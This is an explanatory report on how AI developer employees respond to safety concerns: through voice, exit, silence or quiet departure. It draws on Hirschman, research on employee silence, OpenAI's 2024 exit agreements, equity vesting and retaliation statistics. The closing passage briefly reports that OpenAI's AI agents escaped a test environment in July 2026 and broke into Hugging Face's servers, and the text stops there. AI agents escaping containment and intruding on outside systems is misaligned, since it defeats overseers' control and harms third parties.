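# Voice, exit and quiet departure: how safety concerns travel, or get lost, inside AI developers

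## Exit, voice, loyalty and silence: what the terms mean

Exit, voice and silence are ways a member of an organization can respond when they think something in it has gone wrong. Exit means leaving, whether or not the person gives a reason. Voice means trying to change what the organization does by raising the concern with someone who could act on it. Silence means staying and knowingly withholding the concern. The first two terms come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which dealt with firms, political parties and states. Workplace researchers later applied them to employees.

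The terms have a practical use at companies that build advanced AI models. These companies test their own models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and the results affect whether and how they release a model. The larger ones have a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. Outsiders mostly see a published summary of the results. The people who ran the tests know more. If one of them thinks the work was unsound, what anyone else learns depends a good deal on what that person does next.

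In a hypothetical case, Ruth, an engineer at an AI developer, is reading the logs of a dangerous-capability test nine days before a release. The test gave the model ninety hacking tasks. A time limit stopped the model partway through forty-one of them, and the scoring program counted all forty-one as failures. The summary sent to the company's leaders puts the model safely below the danger threshold. Ruth thinks the model might have crossed the threshold with more time. She could be wrong, since it might have failed those tasks anyway.

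### Hirschman's argument

Hirschman observed that the quality of any firm, party or state will sometimes slip, often in ways it could repair, and that the people in charge need some way to find out. One way is exit, when members or customers leave. Managers can tell from falling sales or subscriptions that something is wrong, but not what. Exit is the ordinary mechanism of the market, where unhappy customers can buy elsewhere without explaining why. The other way is voice, when members stay and complain, and even a clumsy complaint usually includes a reason. Voice is closer to politics. It ranges from grumbling to violent protest, takes effort, and is never certain to work.

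Hirschman concluded that the easier it is to leave, the less reason members have to complain, so managers may hear very little when everyone can leave easily. He also thought that the members who care most about quality tend to leave first.

Loyalty slows this down. Hirschman used the word for an attachment that makes members reluctant to leave even when leaving would benefit them. Reluctant members stay longer and have a motive to spend that time arguing. This also gives managers time to hear the complaint and fix the problem before the people who understand it leave. Loyal members may still leave eventually. If Ruth is loyal, she uses the nine days to press for a second run of the test. Without that attachment, she accepts an offer from a competitor, and her manager learns only that an engineer has resigned.

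Managers learn little from exit, and almost nothing when only one employee leaves. A shop owner notices when a tenth of the customers disappear, but a company with hundreds of engineers and ordinary turnover has no particular reason to treat one resignation as significant.

Hirschman later softened his view that voice falls as exit rises. Writing in 1993 about East Germany, he described how the mass departures of 1989 drove others, who wanted to stay, to protest for change. Hirschman (2008), in *Exit and voice*, defined exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication, and added that the two do not exclude each other. Ruth, for example, can argue before or after she leaves.

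The political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder turned the argument into a small game between a citizen and a government, and it carries over to an employee and an employer. Suppose the company has taken away something that Ruth values at 1, here a sound test, and has gained 1 for itself by doing so. Leaving is worth E to her. Keeping her is worth L to the company. Complaining costs her c. The possible endings are these:

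| What happens | Ruth gets | The company gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves without complaining | E | 1 |
| She stays without complaining | 0 | 1 + L |
| She complains and the company gives way | 1 − c | L |
| She complains, the company ignores her, she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She complains, the company ignores her, she stays | −c | 1 + L |

The solution starts from the end, with Ruth's choice after the company has ignored her. She leaves only if E is greater than zero. If E is below zero, she will stay, and the company does best to ignore her, because 1 + L is more than L. If E is above zero, the company is choosing between L (give way and keep her) and 1 (ignore her and lose her), so it gives way only when L is greater than 1. So a complaint works only when it comes from someone who could credibly leave and whom the company would badly miss. Even that person will complain only if 1 − c is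 greater than E, and otherwise she leaves.

This model usefully corrects the simple view that people complain less when they can leave more easily, because here the possibility of exit gives a complaint its force. But both players in the game know everything from the start, including the grievance, so the complaint works only as pressure. The more worrying situation at an AI developer may be one in which the people approving a release do not know that forty-one tasks ran out of time, and would have acted if they had known. Ruth's complaint would be useful to them even if she had no power.

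### Neglect, and a second meaning of loyalty

Hirschman's customers could leave or complain. Employees can also stay and stop caring, a response that the management researcher Dan Farrell added in 1983 and called neglect. *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues, 1988) arranges the four responses on two axes, active to passive and constructive to destructive. Voice is active and constructive, while exit is active and destructive. Loyalty is passive and constructive, because the employee waits and hopes for things to improve. Neglect is passive and destructive, and shows up as lateness, absence, lost interest and more mistakes.

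If Ruth responded with neglect, she would shrug off the problem, stop reading logs closely and let the next test go out with the same time limit. With loyalty in the 1988 sense, she would get on with her work and trust the safety team to catch the problem.

That second meaning of loyalty differs considerably from Hirschman's. For him, loyalty was a feeling that affects the choice between leaving and complaining, and he generally expected it to produce more complaint. In the four-part scheme, loyalty is something people do instead of complaining. Researchers disagree about how benign it is. Farrell's own 1983 study, which mapped how people judge the similarity of different reactions to a bad job, placed loyalty slightly on the destructive side. That placement seems more natural for safety concerns, because a faulty test stays faulty whether the employee who says nothing about it is hopeful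 or bitter.

Rusbult and colleagues defined "destructive" by an act's effect on the relationship between employee and employer and on the immediate source of the trouble. They said that a destructive act in this sense could still have good effects in other ways. Their definition of exit includes transfers, job searches and thoughts of quitting, but in this report exit means only leaving the organization.

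The same paper offers some evidence on when people choose each response. It combined an experiment in which 128 psychology students read about an employee with an erratic supervisor and said how they would react, a survey of real employees, and a laboratory study in which working conditions got worse over time. People who had been satisfied before the trouble began, or who had put a lot into the job (years of service, training that would be useless elsewhere, friends at work), tended towards voice and loyalty and away from exit and neglect. Good alternatives elsewhere encouraged both exit and voice. That last result is hard to reconcile with the seesaw, on which an easy way out should make people quieter, but it fits the game above fairly well. If it applies to AI engineers, those with offers from several companies should be more willing than most both to complain and to leave. It is doubtful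 how far it does apply, because the students were reacting to a story about muddled instructions from a boss, and a worry that a product might hurt strangers is a different kind of dissatisfaction.

### Why silence needs its own place

For anyone other than Ruth, the most important fact is whether she is keeping back something she knows, and none of the four categories quite captures it. Ruth would say nothing if she were loyal or if she were neglectful. She might also say nothing out of fear, even if she worked hard and disliked the company.

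*Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) treats silence as a subject of study in its own right. Employees use upward voice when they choose to pass suggestions, concerns or information about problems to someone higher in the organization, and they are silent when they withhold such input. Employees can be silent in this sense only if they have something to withhold, so a colleague of Ruth's who never opened the logs is not being silent about the time limit.

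Voice and silence, meaning how much people speak up and how much they hold back, are only weakly related. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2020) pooled earlier studies and found a correlation between them of only −0.15. If they were opposites, it would be near −1. Differences in voice account for about two percent of the differences in silence. Voice is more closely related to whether people think speaking up will have any effect, while silence is more closely related to psychological safety, the sense that one can speak at work without suffering for it.

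Ruth may talk more than anyone else in every review meeting, with opinions on the dashboards and the hiring plan, and still keep quiet about the forty-one tasks because the man who set the time limit decides her promotion. Managers who judge their company's health by the number of concerns that reach them are measuring voice and learn very little about silence.

### Quiet departure in two senses

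In a quiet departure, someone leaves because of a concern but does not state it. Most resignations are not quiet departures, because people leave for other reasons, such as money, family, boredom or starting a company. The word "quiet" does not specify who does not hear the concern.

Suppose Ruth writes a four-page memo about the time limit, argues over it for a week with the test team and her director, loses, and resigns after the release. Her public farewell thanks her colleagues and mentions a long holiday. Her departure is quiet only to the public. Inside the company, the memo is on a server, a dozen people remember the argument, and a later investigator with access could reconstruct what she thought and why her director disagreed.

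Now suppose she writes no memo, tells her manager she wants a change, and posts the same farewell. She has been quiet towards everybody. If nobody else noticed the time limit, the knowledge that it distorted the test has left the building with her. (A person can also be quiet towards the employer alone, by giving an anodyne reason at the door and going to a newspaper a month later.)

A reader of farewell posts cannot tell whether the company heard a leaver's concern and rejected it or never heard it at all, and often cannot tell either case from an ordinary change of job. The number of staff who leave without giving a public reason is therefore a poor guide to how much their employers failed to learn. A company can make the opposite mistake by citing a leaver's public silence as evidence that she had no complaint.

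### General warnings, specific claims and whistleblowing

When someone does speak, what they say matters as much as the fact that they spoke. If Ruth says that the company "has stopped taking safety seriously", she has given a general warning, meaning a statement that something is dangerous or badly run which names no act, decision, system or date that anyone could check. If she says that a time limit stopped forty-one of ninety tasks in the hacking test before this release, and that the summary for the leadership counted them as failures, she has made a specific claim, which someone else could check by counting the tasks in the logs.

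Many statements fall between a general warning and a specific claim. "Our capability tests are rushed" at least identifies a department. A workable test of specificity is whether a competent stranger with access to the records would know where to look and what finding would prove the speaker wrong. If a specific claim is false, the company can refute it, which it can't do with a general warning. A specific claim also doesn't have to be public, and Ruth could make hers privately to one director.

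Whistleblowing is the disclosure, by a current or former member, of suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organization who may be able to act. Whether it counts as voice depends on the definition. Rusbult and colleagues listed it as one form of voice, alongside talking to a supervisor and calling in a union. Morrison (2022), in a sequel to *Employee Voice and Silence*, defined voice more narrowly as informal upward communication meant to bring improvement, and left out whistleblowing to outsiders. The narrower definition suits research on everyday suggestions at work but fits AI developers less well, because there the same concern may go first to a manager, then to the board and then to a regulator, and it would be strange to stop calling it voice partway through.

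In the wider usage, most whistleblowing is a form of voice, but voice also includes much that is not whistleblowing. When Ruth tells the test team that she would have picked harder tasks, she is disagreeing about method. When she tells a board member that the release summary misreports the test, she is blowing the whistle internally, and if she tells a regulator the same thing, she is blowing it externally. The line between disagreement and whistleblowing is blurred, since almost any criticism of a dangerous-capability test implies some danger.

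### Who receives a concern at an AI developer

Ruth's first listener will usually be her manager or the safety team that ran the test. The levels above them differ between companies. Under the safety framework of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders from several departments, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the advisory group. OpenAI set up the committee as an independent oversight body in its *Update on safety and security practices*. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and its remit covers the whole company. Its chair,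 the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), so a concern that reaches the committee can hold up a release. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, the October 2024 version of the safety framework gave a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of overseeing the policy and receiving reports that the company was not following it.

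These arrangements shift, sometimes within months. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company considered the original version obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The same month it dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). An engineer who knew in the spring whom to tell about a concern might have had to find out again in the autumn.

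Ruth may also not want to report under her own name, for fear of retaliation, meaning harmful treatment for raising a concern. She might report anonymously, so that the recipient does not know who sent the report, or confidentially, so that the recipient knows but promises not to tell. Some organizations employ an ombudsperson, who works outside the management line, hears concerns confidentially and informally, gives advice and reports patterns to top leadership. Others run a dissent channel, in which an employee files a disagreement with a decision and senior people owe her a considered reply. In an information escrow, a third party holds her sealed report and releases it only when a set condition is met, for instance when a second engineer files a matching one. If Ruth has already left, what she can say may depend heavily on whether she signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract term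 that forbids her to criticize her old employer, sometimes even truthfully.

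## Why employees with concerns stay silent or give up speaking

Ruth could tell her manager, the safety team or the board about the time limit, but she may tell nobody. The two main explanations in research on employee silence are fear, the belief that speaking up is risky, and futility, the belief that it won't change anything.

The two call for different remedies. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Ruth values a second run of the test at 100 and puts the chance that a complaint would get her one at 2 percent. Complaining is then worth 2 to her, so she keeps quiet if she puts the harm from annoyed colleagues and a slower promotion at 10. A promise of confidentiality that cuts the harm to 3 doesn't change her mind. A director with a record of answering complaints, and sometimes acting on them, might raise the chance to 20 percent, which would be enough for her to speak. Her colleague Omar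 also values the second run at 100, and he already expects a fair hearing from the director but dreads his own boss. He puts the chance at 50 percent and the harm at 60. He would speak if he were protected from his boss, but not if the director were only slightly more responsive.

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) compares the choice between speaking up and staying silent to a calculation, but warns that this comparison leaves out emotion. People who are already frightened remember other frightening cases more easily, so they overestimate the danger.

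### Fear

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries, all of them students in part-time MBA classes at a large city university. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up where they worked. They feared or expected the following:

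| What held them back | People, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Getting a name as a troublemaker or complainer | 12 |
| Damaging a working relationship | 11 |
| Speaking up would make no difference | 10 |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion | 9 |
| Upsetting or harming someone else | 8 |

Most people gave more than one reason, so the rows overlap, and the ranking means little because the first and fourth rows differ by only three people. More strikingly, much of the fear had nothing to do with formal punishment, so a company rule against firing people who complain wouldn't address it. The interviewees worried that colleagues would come to think of them as difficult and stop sharing information and helping out, and that their own work would suffer.

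The researchers told volunteers the subject when recruiting them, then asked for examples of silence, so 34 out of 40 is a poor guide to how common silence is elsewhere. A somewhat better guide is a survey at one Fortune 100 multinational, in which the management professor James Detert found that 51 percent of employees felt safe speaking up most of the time, according to UT Austin's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009).

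The writer Josh Levs complains that many businesses tell employees all ideas are welcome without addressing the career damage they fear. Amy Edmondson, the Harvard Business School professor who popularized the term "psychological safety", found in a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company that teams whose members felt safe did more to learn from their mistakes, for instance by discussing errors openly. Safety can differ between teams, so Ruth might talk freely in her own group and say nothing in front of the people who built the test.

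Some silence involves very little conscious fear. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked at rules about speaking up that people take for granted and may never have tested. They began with interviews at a large corporation, ran a survey to see whether the same beliefs turned up more widely, and then built questionnaires for five of them in two further studies. The five beliefs helped to explain who stays silent, over and above the causes that researchers already knew about. The blog *From the pages* (2012), in its notes on the paper, lists them. Put loosely, they are:

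- Don't criticize something the boss may see as his own work.
- Don't speak without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss.
- Expect speaking up to hurt your career.

The rule about solid data could silence Ruth more effectively than any threat. She can show that the time limit cut off forty-one tasks, but she can't show that the model is dangerous unless someone reruns the test, which is what she would be asking for. Safety concerns are often about missing evidence, as hers is. A policy against retaliation doesn't remove the rule, so her manager would have to make clear, probably more than once, that a worry can be worth hearing before anyone has proved it.

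### Futility

When researchers ask people why they hold back, futility is often a more common answer than fear. Detert, Burris and Harrison analyzed answers from 439 full-time American workers in the Cornell National Social Survey. Just over a quarter said they had kept quiet about routine problems and possible improvements to avoid wasting their time, and about a fifth said they had done so out of fear. In another study by the same group, quoted in Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015), people gave futility as a reason 1.8 times as often as fear. Managers can miss this silence because employees who withhold some concerns may still raise others. In the Cornell survey, 42 percent of the workers spoke up from time to time but also withheld things when they saw nothing to gain.

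These figures don't fit well with the finding in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* that silence is more closely tied to feeling unsafe. That finding rests on broader evidence. According to a summary on the site Psych Safety, the meta-analysis pooled 162 papers, and a six-month panel study replicated its findings and also tested for reverse causation.

This may be partly because the Cornell workers were answering about routine matters. People may also find "there was no point" easier to admit than "I was scared", even to themselves. Fear probably matters more for a concern like Ruth's, which reflects badly on the man who decides her promotion, than it did in the Cornell survey. Some people will have both reasons. *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, by Morrison and See, describes three studies (a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a second employee survey)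 in which a sense of powerlessness played a key part in people's decisions to withhold concerns. Someone without power has reason to think both that the boss won't listen and that the boss could hurt her.

Research Square explains what this means for managers. To persuade people that speaking up has an effect, managers have to ask for ideas, consider them, and explain what became of them, including why any were dropped. To make people feel safe, managers have to watch how they and others react to whoever speaks, protect that person from a backlash, and offer several ways to raise sensitive subjects, such as private meetings, anonymous surveys and meetings with the boss's boss. A company could be very good at asking for and responding to ideas and still never hear about the forty-one tasks.

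### How silence spreads

Employees also pick up these beliefs from one another. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that strong forces in many organizations lead employees in general to withhold information about problems. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account of their theory, starts with managers. Most people dislike criticism, and managers tend to find it less accurate and more threatening when it comes from subordinates. Some also assume that employees are mainly out for themselves, that the people at the top know best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. Managers who think this way make decisions without consulting employees, seldom ask for feedback and show annoyance when they get it. Employees discuss what they have seen and conclude that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both.

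The conclusion can be wrong. Suppose a colleague of Ruth's objects to a test plan and then misses a promotion for an unrelated reason. People who know about both events may connect them, and the belief that the company punishes objectors may spread. A few ignored suggestions can also convince people that managers ignore every suggestion. Leaders hear no objections and may assume that everyone agrees. Morrison and Milliken built this model from earlier research, not from a sample of companies, so it explains how silence could spread but doesn't show how often it does.

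The interviews from 2003 offer some support. Of the 34 people who had kept an issue to themselves, 26 thought colleagues knew about it and were also uncomfortable raising it. A man at a nonprofit said staff generally didn't tell project directors about holes in the research process. If AI developers resemble his employer, several engineers may have noticed the time limit and each assumed that the others had good reasons for saying nothing.

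### From silence to resignation

One interviewee, who worked in information systems, raised a concern about some policies. His superiors told him to shut up and said he was becoming a troublemaker. He couldn't risk losing the job, so he stayed, in what he called "a detached mode". A man at an accounting firm said similar pressure to stop questioning how things worked had contributed to his leaving.

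*Quitting before leaving* (Burris, Detert and Chiaburu, 2008) examined this kind of detachment among 499 managers in the restaurant industry. Those who intended to leave spoke up less. Intention to leave also helped explain why managers with abusive bosses, or poor relationships with their bosses, spoke up less. Emotional commitment to the company did not predict voice, which fits poorly with Hirschman's idea that attachment makes people argue. The title suggests that people first withdraw, then go quiet, then leave. The results are consistent with that sequence, but the study measured intentions rather than resignations, and people might instead give up on speaking first and then start looking for another job.

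The result need not contradict the finding of Rusbult and colleagues that good alternatives elsewhere encourage voice, because having other offers is different from having decided to take one. An engineer with three offers can risk an argument with her director, but she has little reason to start it once she has privately accepted one of them.

Speaking up can precede higher turnover. In *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, McClean, Burris and Detert (2013) followed 136 restaurants over two periods. They examined how open the management team was to change, how much managers took part in decisions, and what resources managers had access to. Restaurants whose employees spoke up more had higher turnover when any of these was low, and lower turnover when it was high. The study compared whole restaurants, so it can't show that the employees who spoke up were the ones who left.

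Two of those three conditions concern what a manager is able to do, so a sympathetic manager isn't enough. The head of Ruth's test team might fully agree with her complaint but have no computing time for a second run and no seat at the release meeting. Ruth would learn that even a boss who is on her side can't change anything, which may discourage her more than a stubborn boss would.

In *Expectations, Wage Hikes, and Worker Voice*, Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham describe a randomized trial in a very different workplace, garment factories in India. Just after a disappointing pay rise, they let randomly chosen workers give anonymous feedback on their conditions, supervisors and job satisfaction. Turnover and absenteeism fell among those workers. This is good evidence that voice can prevent exit, as Hirschman thought. It is less reassuring about safety, because a company might keep its staff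 by asking for their views without fixing a faulty safety test they had reported.

If employees stop raising concerns before they resign, much of what they know may be lost by the time they leave. Suppose that in January Ruth reports that a time limit is too short. Her manager thanks her and nothing happens. In February she notices a second fault, in how the scoring program treats partial answers, and doesn't bother to mention it. By March she is only skimming the logs, and she misses a third. She resigns in May. The first fault is in an email that someone could find. Only Ruth knows about the second, though a good conversation in her last week might bring it out. Nobody knows about the third, so no conversation will reveal it. Her manager has heard no complaints since January and may think he solved the problem.

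An attentive manager might notice that an employee's behavior changes before they resign. Gardner, Van Iddekinge and Hom, in *Pre-Quitting Behaviors*, asked people who had left their jobs, and their managers, what had changed beforehand. The measure they built from the answers helped predict who would later resign, even after they accounted for known causes of resignation. A manager can use such signs to recognize that someone is about to leave, but not to tell whether the reason is a safety concern, such as a faulty test, or something unrelated, such as a shorter commute.

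### What AI employees think of internal channels

Much less is known about AI developers. The most direct evidence comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees. In July 2025 it began a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The launch announcement, AIWI's *AI Companies*, reported that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employers' internal systems.

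The finding is based partly on interviews with current and former employees of leading developers. One felt uncomfortable asking how the reporting procedure worked. Another expected that using it would bring subtle, indirect consequences, more than outright dismissal. The MBA students described a very similar fear. Discomfort about asking is a separate obstacle, because an employee who doesn't know the procedure can't judge its risks or its chances of success, and may feel that asking about it marks her as someone with something to report.

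AIWI did not say at the launch how many people it had interviewed or how it had found them. People who agree to talk to a group that supports whistleblowers are probably more worried than their colleagues, and AIWI was making the case for a campaign. The interviews show that some insiders distrust their companies' channels, but not how common that distrust is.

AIWI has since designed a survey that could provide more evidence. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and takes five minutes, or fifteen with the optional second part. The questions cover what concerns people have, what stops them from speaking, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels they would use. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and the university's ethics board approved it. Respondents do not have to name their employer. AIWI tries to screen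 out impostors by controlling where it recruits, including questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and looking for inconsistent responses.

As of June 2026, AIWI had announced a report but posted no results on the survey's page. Any results will describe only the people who chose to answer. They could make distrust look too common, because employees with a grievance have more reason to take part, or too rare, because the most frightened may not dare. Nobody can say in advance which effect is larger. The survey page might also put off a cautious engineer, because AIWI promises there that it collects no metadata, then says further down that it checks metadata on how people complete the survey.

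### From restaurants to AI researchers

None of the main studies of silence sampled AI researchers, and percentages from restaurants, hospitals and national surveys should not be applied to them. The closest large sample comes from a business unit of Microsoft, where researchers asked 6,000 employees how often, and on how many of 15 topics, they spoke up to their managers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Employees Speak Up, Companies Win* reports that 17.5 percent did not speak up at all and that only 13.6 percent did so on more than ten topics. These figures don't measure how many employees withheld concerns, because the topics included company strategy and the treatment of staff, and an employee who never raises strategy may have no view on it. They do suggest that employees at a large technology company aren't especially vocal with their managers.

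High pay may not make employees much more likely to speak up. Detert, Burris and Harrison found no significant difference by income or education in how likely people were to stay silent out of fear or a sense of futility. But their survey of 439 people can have included very few who earn as much as a leading AI researcher, so the question is still open for people at that pay level.

Easy access to other jobs should make more difference. *Partial exit and voice in the labor market*, a study of gig workers, argues that when an employer is likely to punish complaints, workers with better alternatives will complain more and leave more. On that reasoning, AI researchers have less to fear from losing a salary than a restaurant manager does, although unvested shares and restrictive contracts can make leaving expensive even for them. Having other options probably does less to reduce the fear of a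 bad reputation. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, many of the people who work on them know each other, and a reputation for being difficult could follow a researcher from one company to the next.

Futility seems likely to be the reason for silence that applies best to AI developers. The restaurant results depend on managers who lack the will or the means to change anything, and AI developers surely have some managers like that. A researcher who can start a new job next month also has less reason than most people to spend a year pressing such a manager for change. Staff who still expect speaking up to work might therefore do it more at an AI developer than at a restaurant chain, and leave sooner once they stop expecting it to. This is an inference from other industries that nobody has tested on AI staff.

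Most of this research also concerns ordinary problems and suggestions, such as a slow process or an unfair rota. Someone who thinks a model could hurt strangers may feel a stronger duty to speak than someone with a complaint about a rota. She may also feel, more strongly than the restaurant manager, that she needs proof before saying something so serious.

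## What speaking up can cost: contracts, unvested shares and dismissal

The people Milliken and colleagues interviewed mostly feared social harm, such as a reputation for complaining. Staff at AI developers may also have a lot of money at stake, because their employers pay them partly in shares. Some have risked losing shares they had already earned, and anyone who leaves or loses their job gives up any that have not yet vested.

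### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing pay they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that month. Many employees received more in equity than in salary. The equity came as profit participation units, which entitle the holder to part of the company's profits. When employees joined, they signed papers saying the company would cancel their units if they didn't sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving. That included vested units, which they had earned by staying long enough.

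A general release usually means only that the two sides drop legal claims against each other, so few employees gave the line much thought. When employees resigned, they received a far longer contract that included a non-disparagement agreement with no end date and a ban on disclosing the contract itself. Even after signing, former staff could sell their units only at sales that OpenAI organized, and OpenAI could exclude them from those sales.

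Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company's leaders to handle very advanced AI responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement, though he expected this to cost him company units worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated to be around 85 percent of his family's wealth.

The agreement still let people complain before they left, but it made complaining afterwards very expensive, which pushed people with concerns towards quiet departure. Those who signed also couldn't reveal that they had. Several prominent people left OpenAI that spring, including its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, who led its work on controlling superhuman AI. *OpenAI exodus*, a round-up of the events, covers the departures and the agreements together, which makes sense because nobody outside could tell whether a leaver who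 said nothing was content or bound by contract.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested units. The second point is a weak defense, since a company rarely has to carry out a threat that nearly everyone obeys. Within about a week of Piper's report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested units whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo's units were no longer at risk. It also released them from non-disparagement agreements, except those in which the company had made the same promise. Former staff still had to protect confidential information.

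On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections mainly cover illegal acts, while nobody yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

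- Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- Give current and former staff an anonymous way to take these concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organization.
- Let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

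OpenAI had just conceded most of the first request. The fourth request is much more demanding. It asks a company to tolerate a breach of confidence by an employee who has decided that the internal process failed, even though the company may well disagree. The signatories accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should first try an adequate anonymous process once one exists.

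### Unvested shares

Speaking up can be expensive even under an ordinary contract. Most technology companies hand over promised shares on a vesting schedule, so the employee comes to own them gradually. Under a common four-year schedule, the employee gets nothing until the end of the first year, then a quarter of the shares (the "cliff"), and the rest in equal installments after that.

Suppose Ruth's employer promised her shares worth $1.6 million on these terms, with an installment every three months after the first year, and that the share price never changes. The cost of leaving two months early depends on when she does it:

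| Ruth leaves after | She keeps | Two more months would have added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | $0 | $400,000 |
| 22 months | $700,000 | $100,000 |
| 46 months | $1,500,000 | $100,000 |

If she finds the faulty test in her tenth month and resigns in protest, she loses $400,000 that she would have received by waiting two more months. Dismissal would cost her that $400,000 plus the $1.2 million she would have earned over the following three years. If she thinks complaining raises her chance of dismissal by five percentage points, her expected loss is 5 percent of $1.6 million, or $80,000. In her forty-sixth month she has $100,000 left to lose, so the same added risk gives an expected loss of $5,000.

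So a recent hire has the most reason to keep quiet. Ruth might reasonably wait until her first shares vest before raising anything, but by then the model would have been in use for about seven weeks. Once she had the shares, she might also prefer leaving to speaking up.

OpenAI dropped the vesting cliff for new employees in December 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company wanted them to take risks without worrying about being dismissed before their first shares vested. The change removes the worst two months of the schedule, but the rest of the money is still at stake. Some people accept the loss, including Jacob Coxon, who forfeited equity when he left Anthropic in 2026.

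### How often people who report suffer for it

The figure of five percentage points was invented, and the real one is hard to find. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who had reported inside their companies account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI warned on this basis that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation.

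The statistic doesn't support that warning, because it includes only people whose reports led to court cases. Suppose 10,000 employees take a concern to their employers, and 1 percent of them suffer retaliation and sue. Another 200 go straight to a regulator, and 5 percent of those suffer retaliation and sue. Internal reporters would then account for 100 of the 110 cases, or 91 percent, even though their risk was only a fifth of the external reporters' risk.

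Court cases are a poor measure in other ways too. Many people who suffer retaliation never sue, because they can't afford to, no law covers their complaint, or they signed a release when they left. Some people sue and lose, sometimes because the employer had a good reason to dismiss them.

Surveys of people who have reported wrongdoing avoid the first problem, since they include people to whom nothing happened. Their results vary widely. In a 2008 study of 7,663 Australian public servants, A. J. Brown and colleagues found that about 22 percent of those who had reported wrongdoing said managers or colleagues had treated them badly. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, found that 79 percent of US employees who reported misconduct in 2020 said they had suffered retaliation. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in definitions and questions, because being ignored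 by colleagues can count as retaliation in one survey and not in another. Both surveys also rely on respondents to judge why somebody treated them badly. Neither covered AI developers, so an engineer like Ruth can conclude only that the risk of retaliation is well above zero and that most retaliation is probably milder than dismissal.

The law gives employees who speak up limited protection. Most American technology workers are employed at will, so their company can dismiss them without giving a reason unless a specific law forbids it. AIWI pointed out that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court. It also cited the Supreme Court's ruling in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act's anti-retaliation rules do not protect someone who reports only inside the company and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. Companies'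 own anti-retaliation clauses and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, provide some of the missing protection.

### Disputed dismissals

Counting cases of retaliation requires deciding why an employer dismissed each person, and AI developers and their former employees have repeatedly disagreed about that. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation.

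In 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comment, and that the company had also objected to a memo about its security he had sent to board members.

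In a third case, which became public in February 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO reported that the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

### The October 2026 firings

The next dispute at OpenAI produced a much fuller public record. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two outside nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

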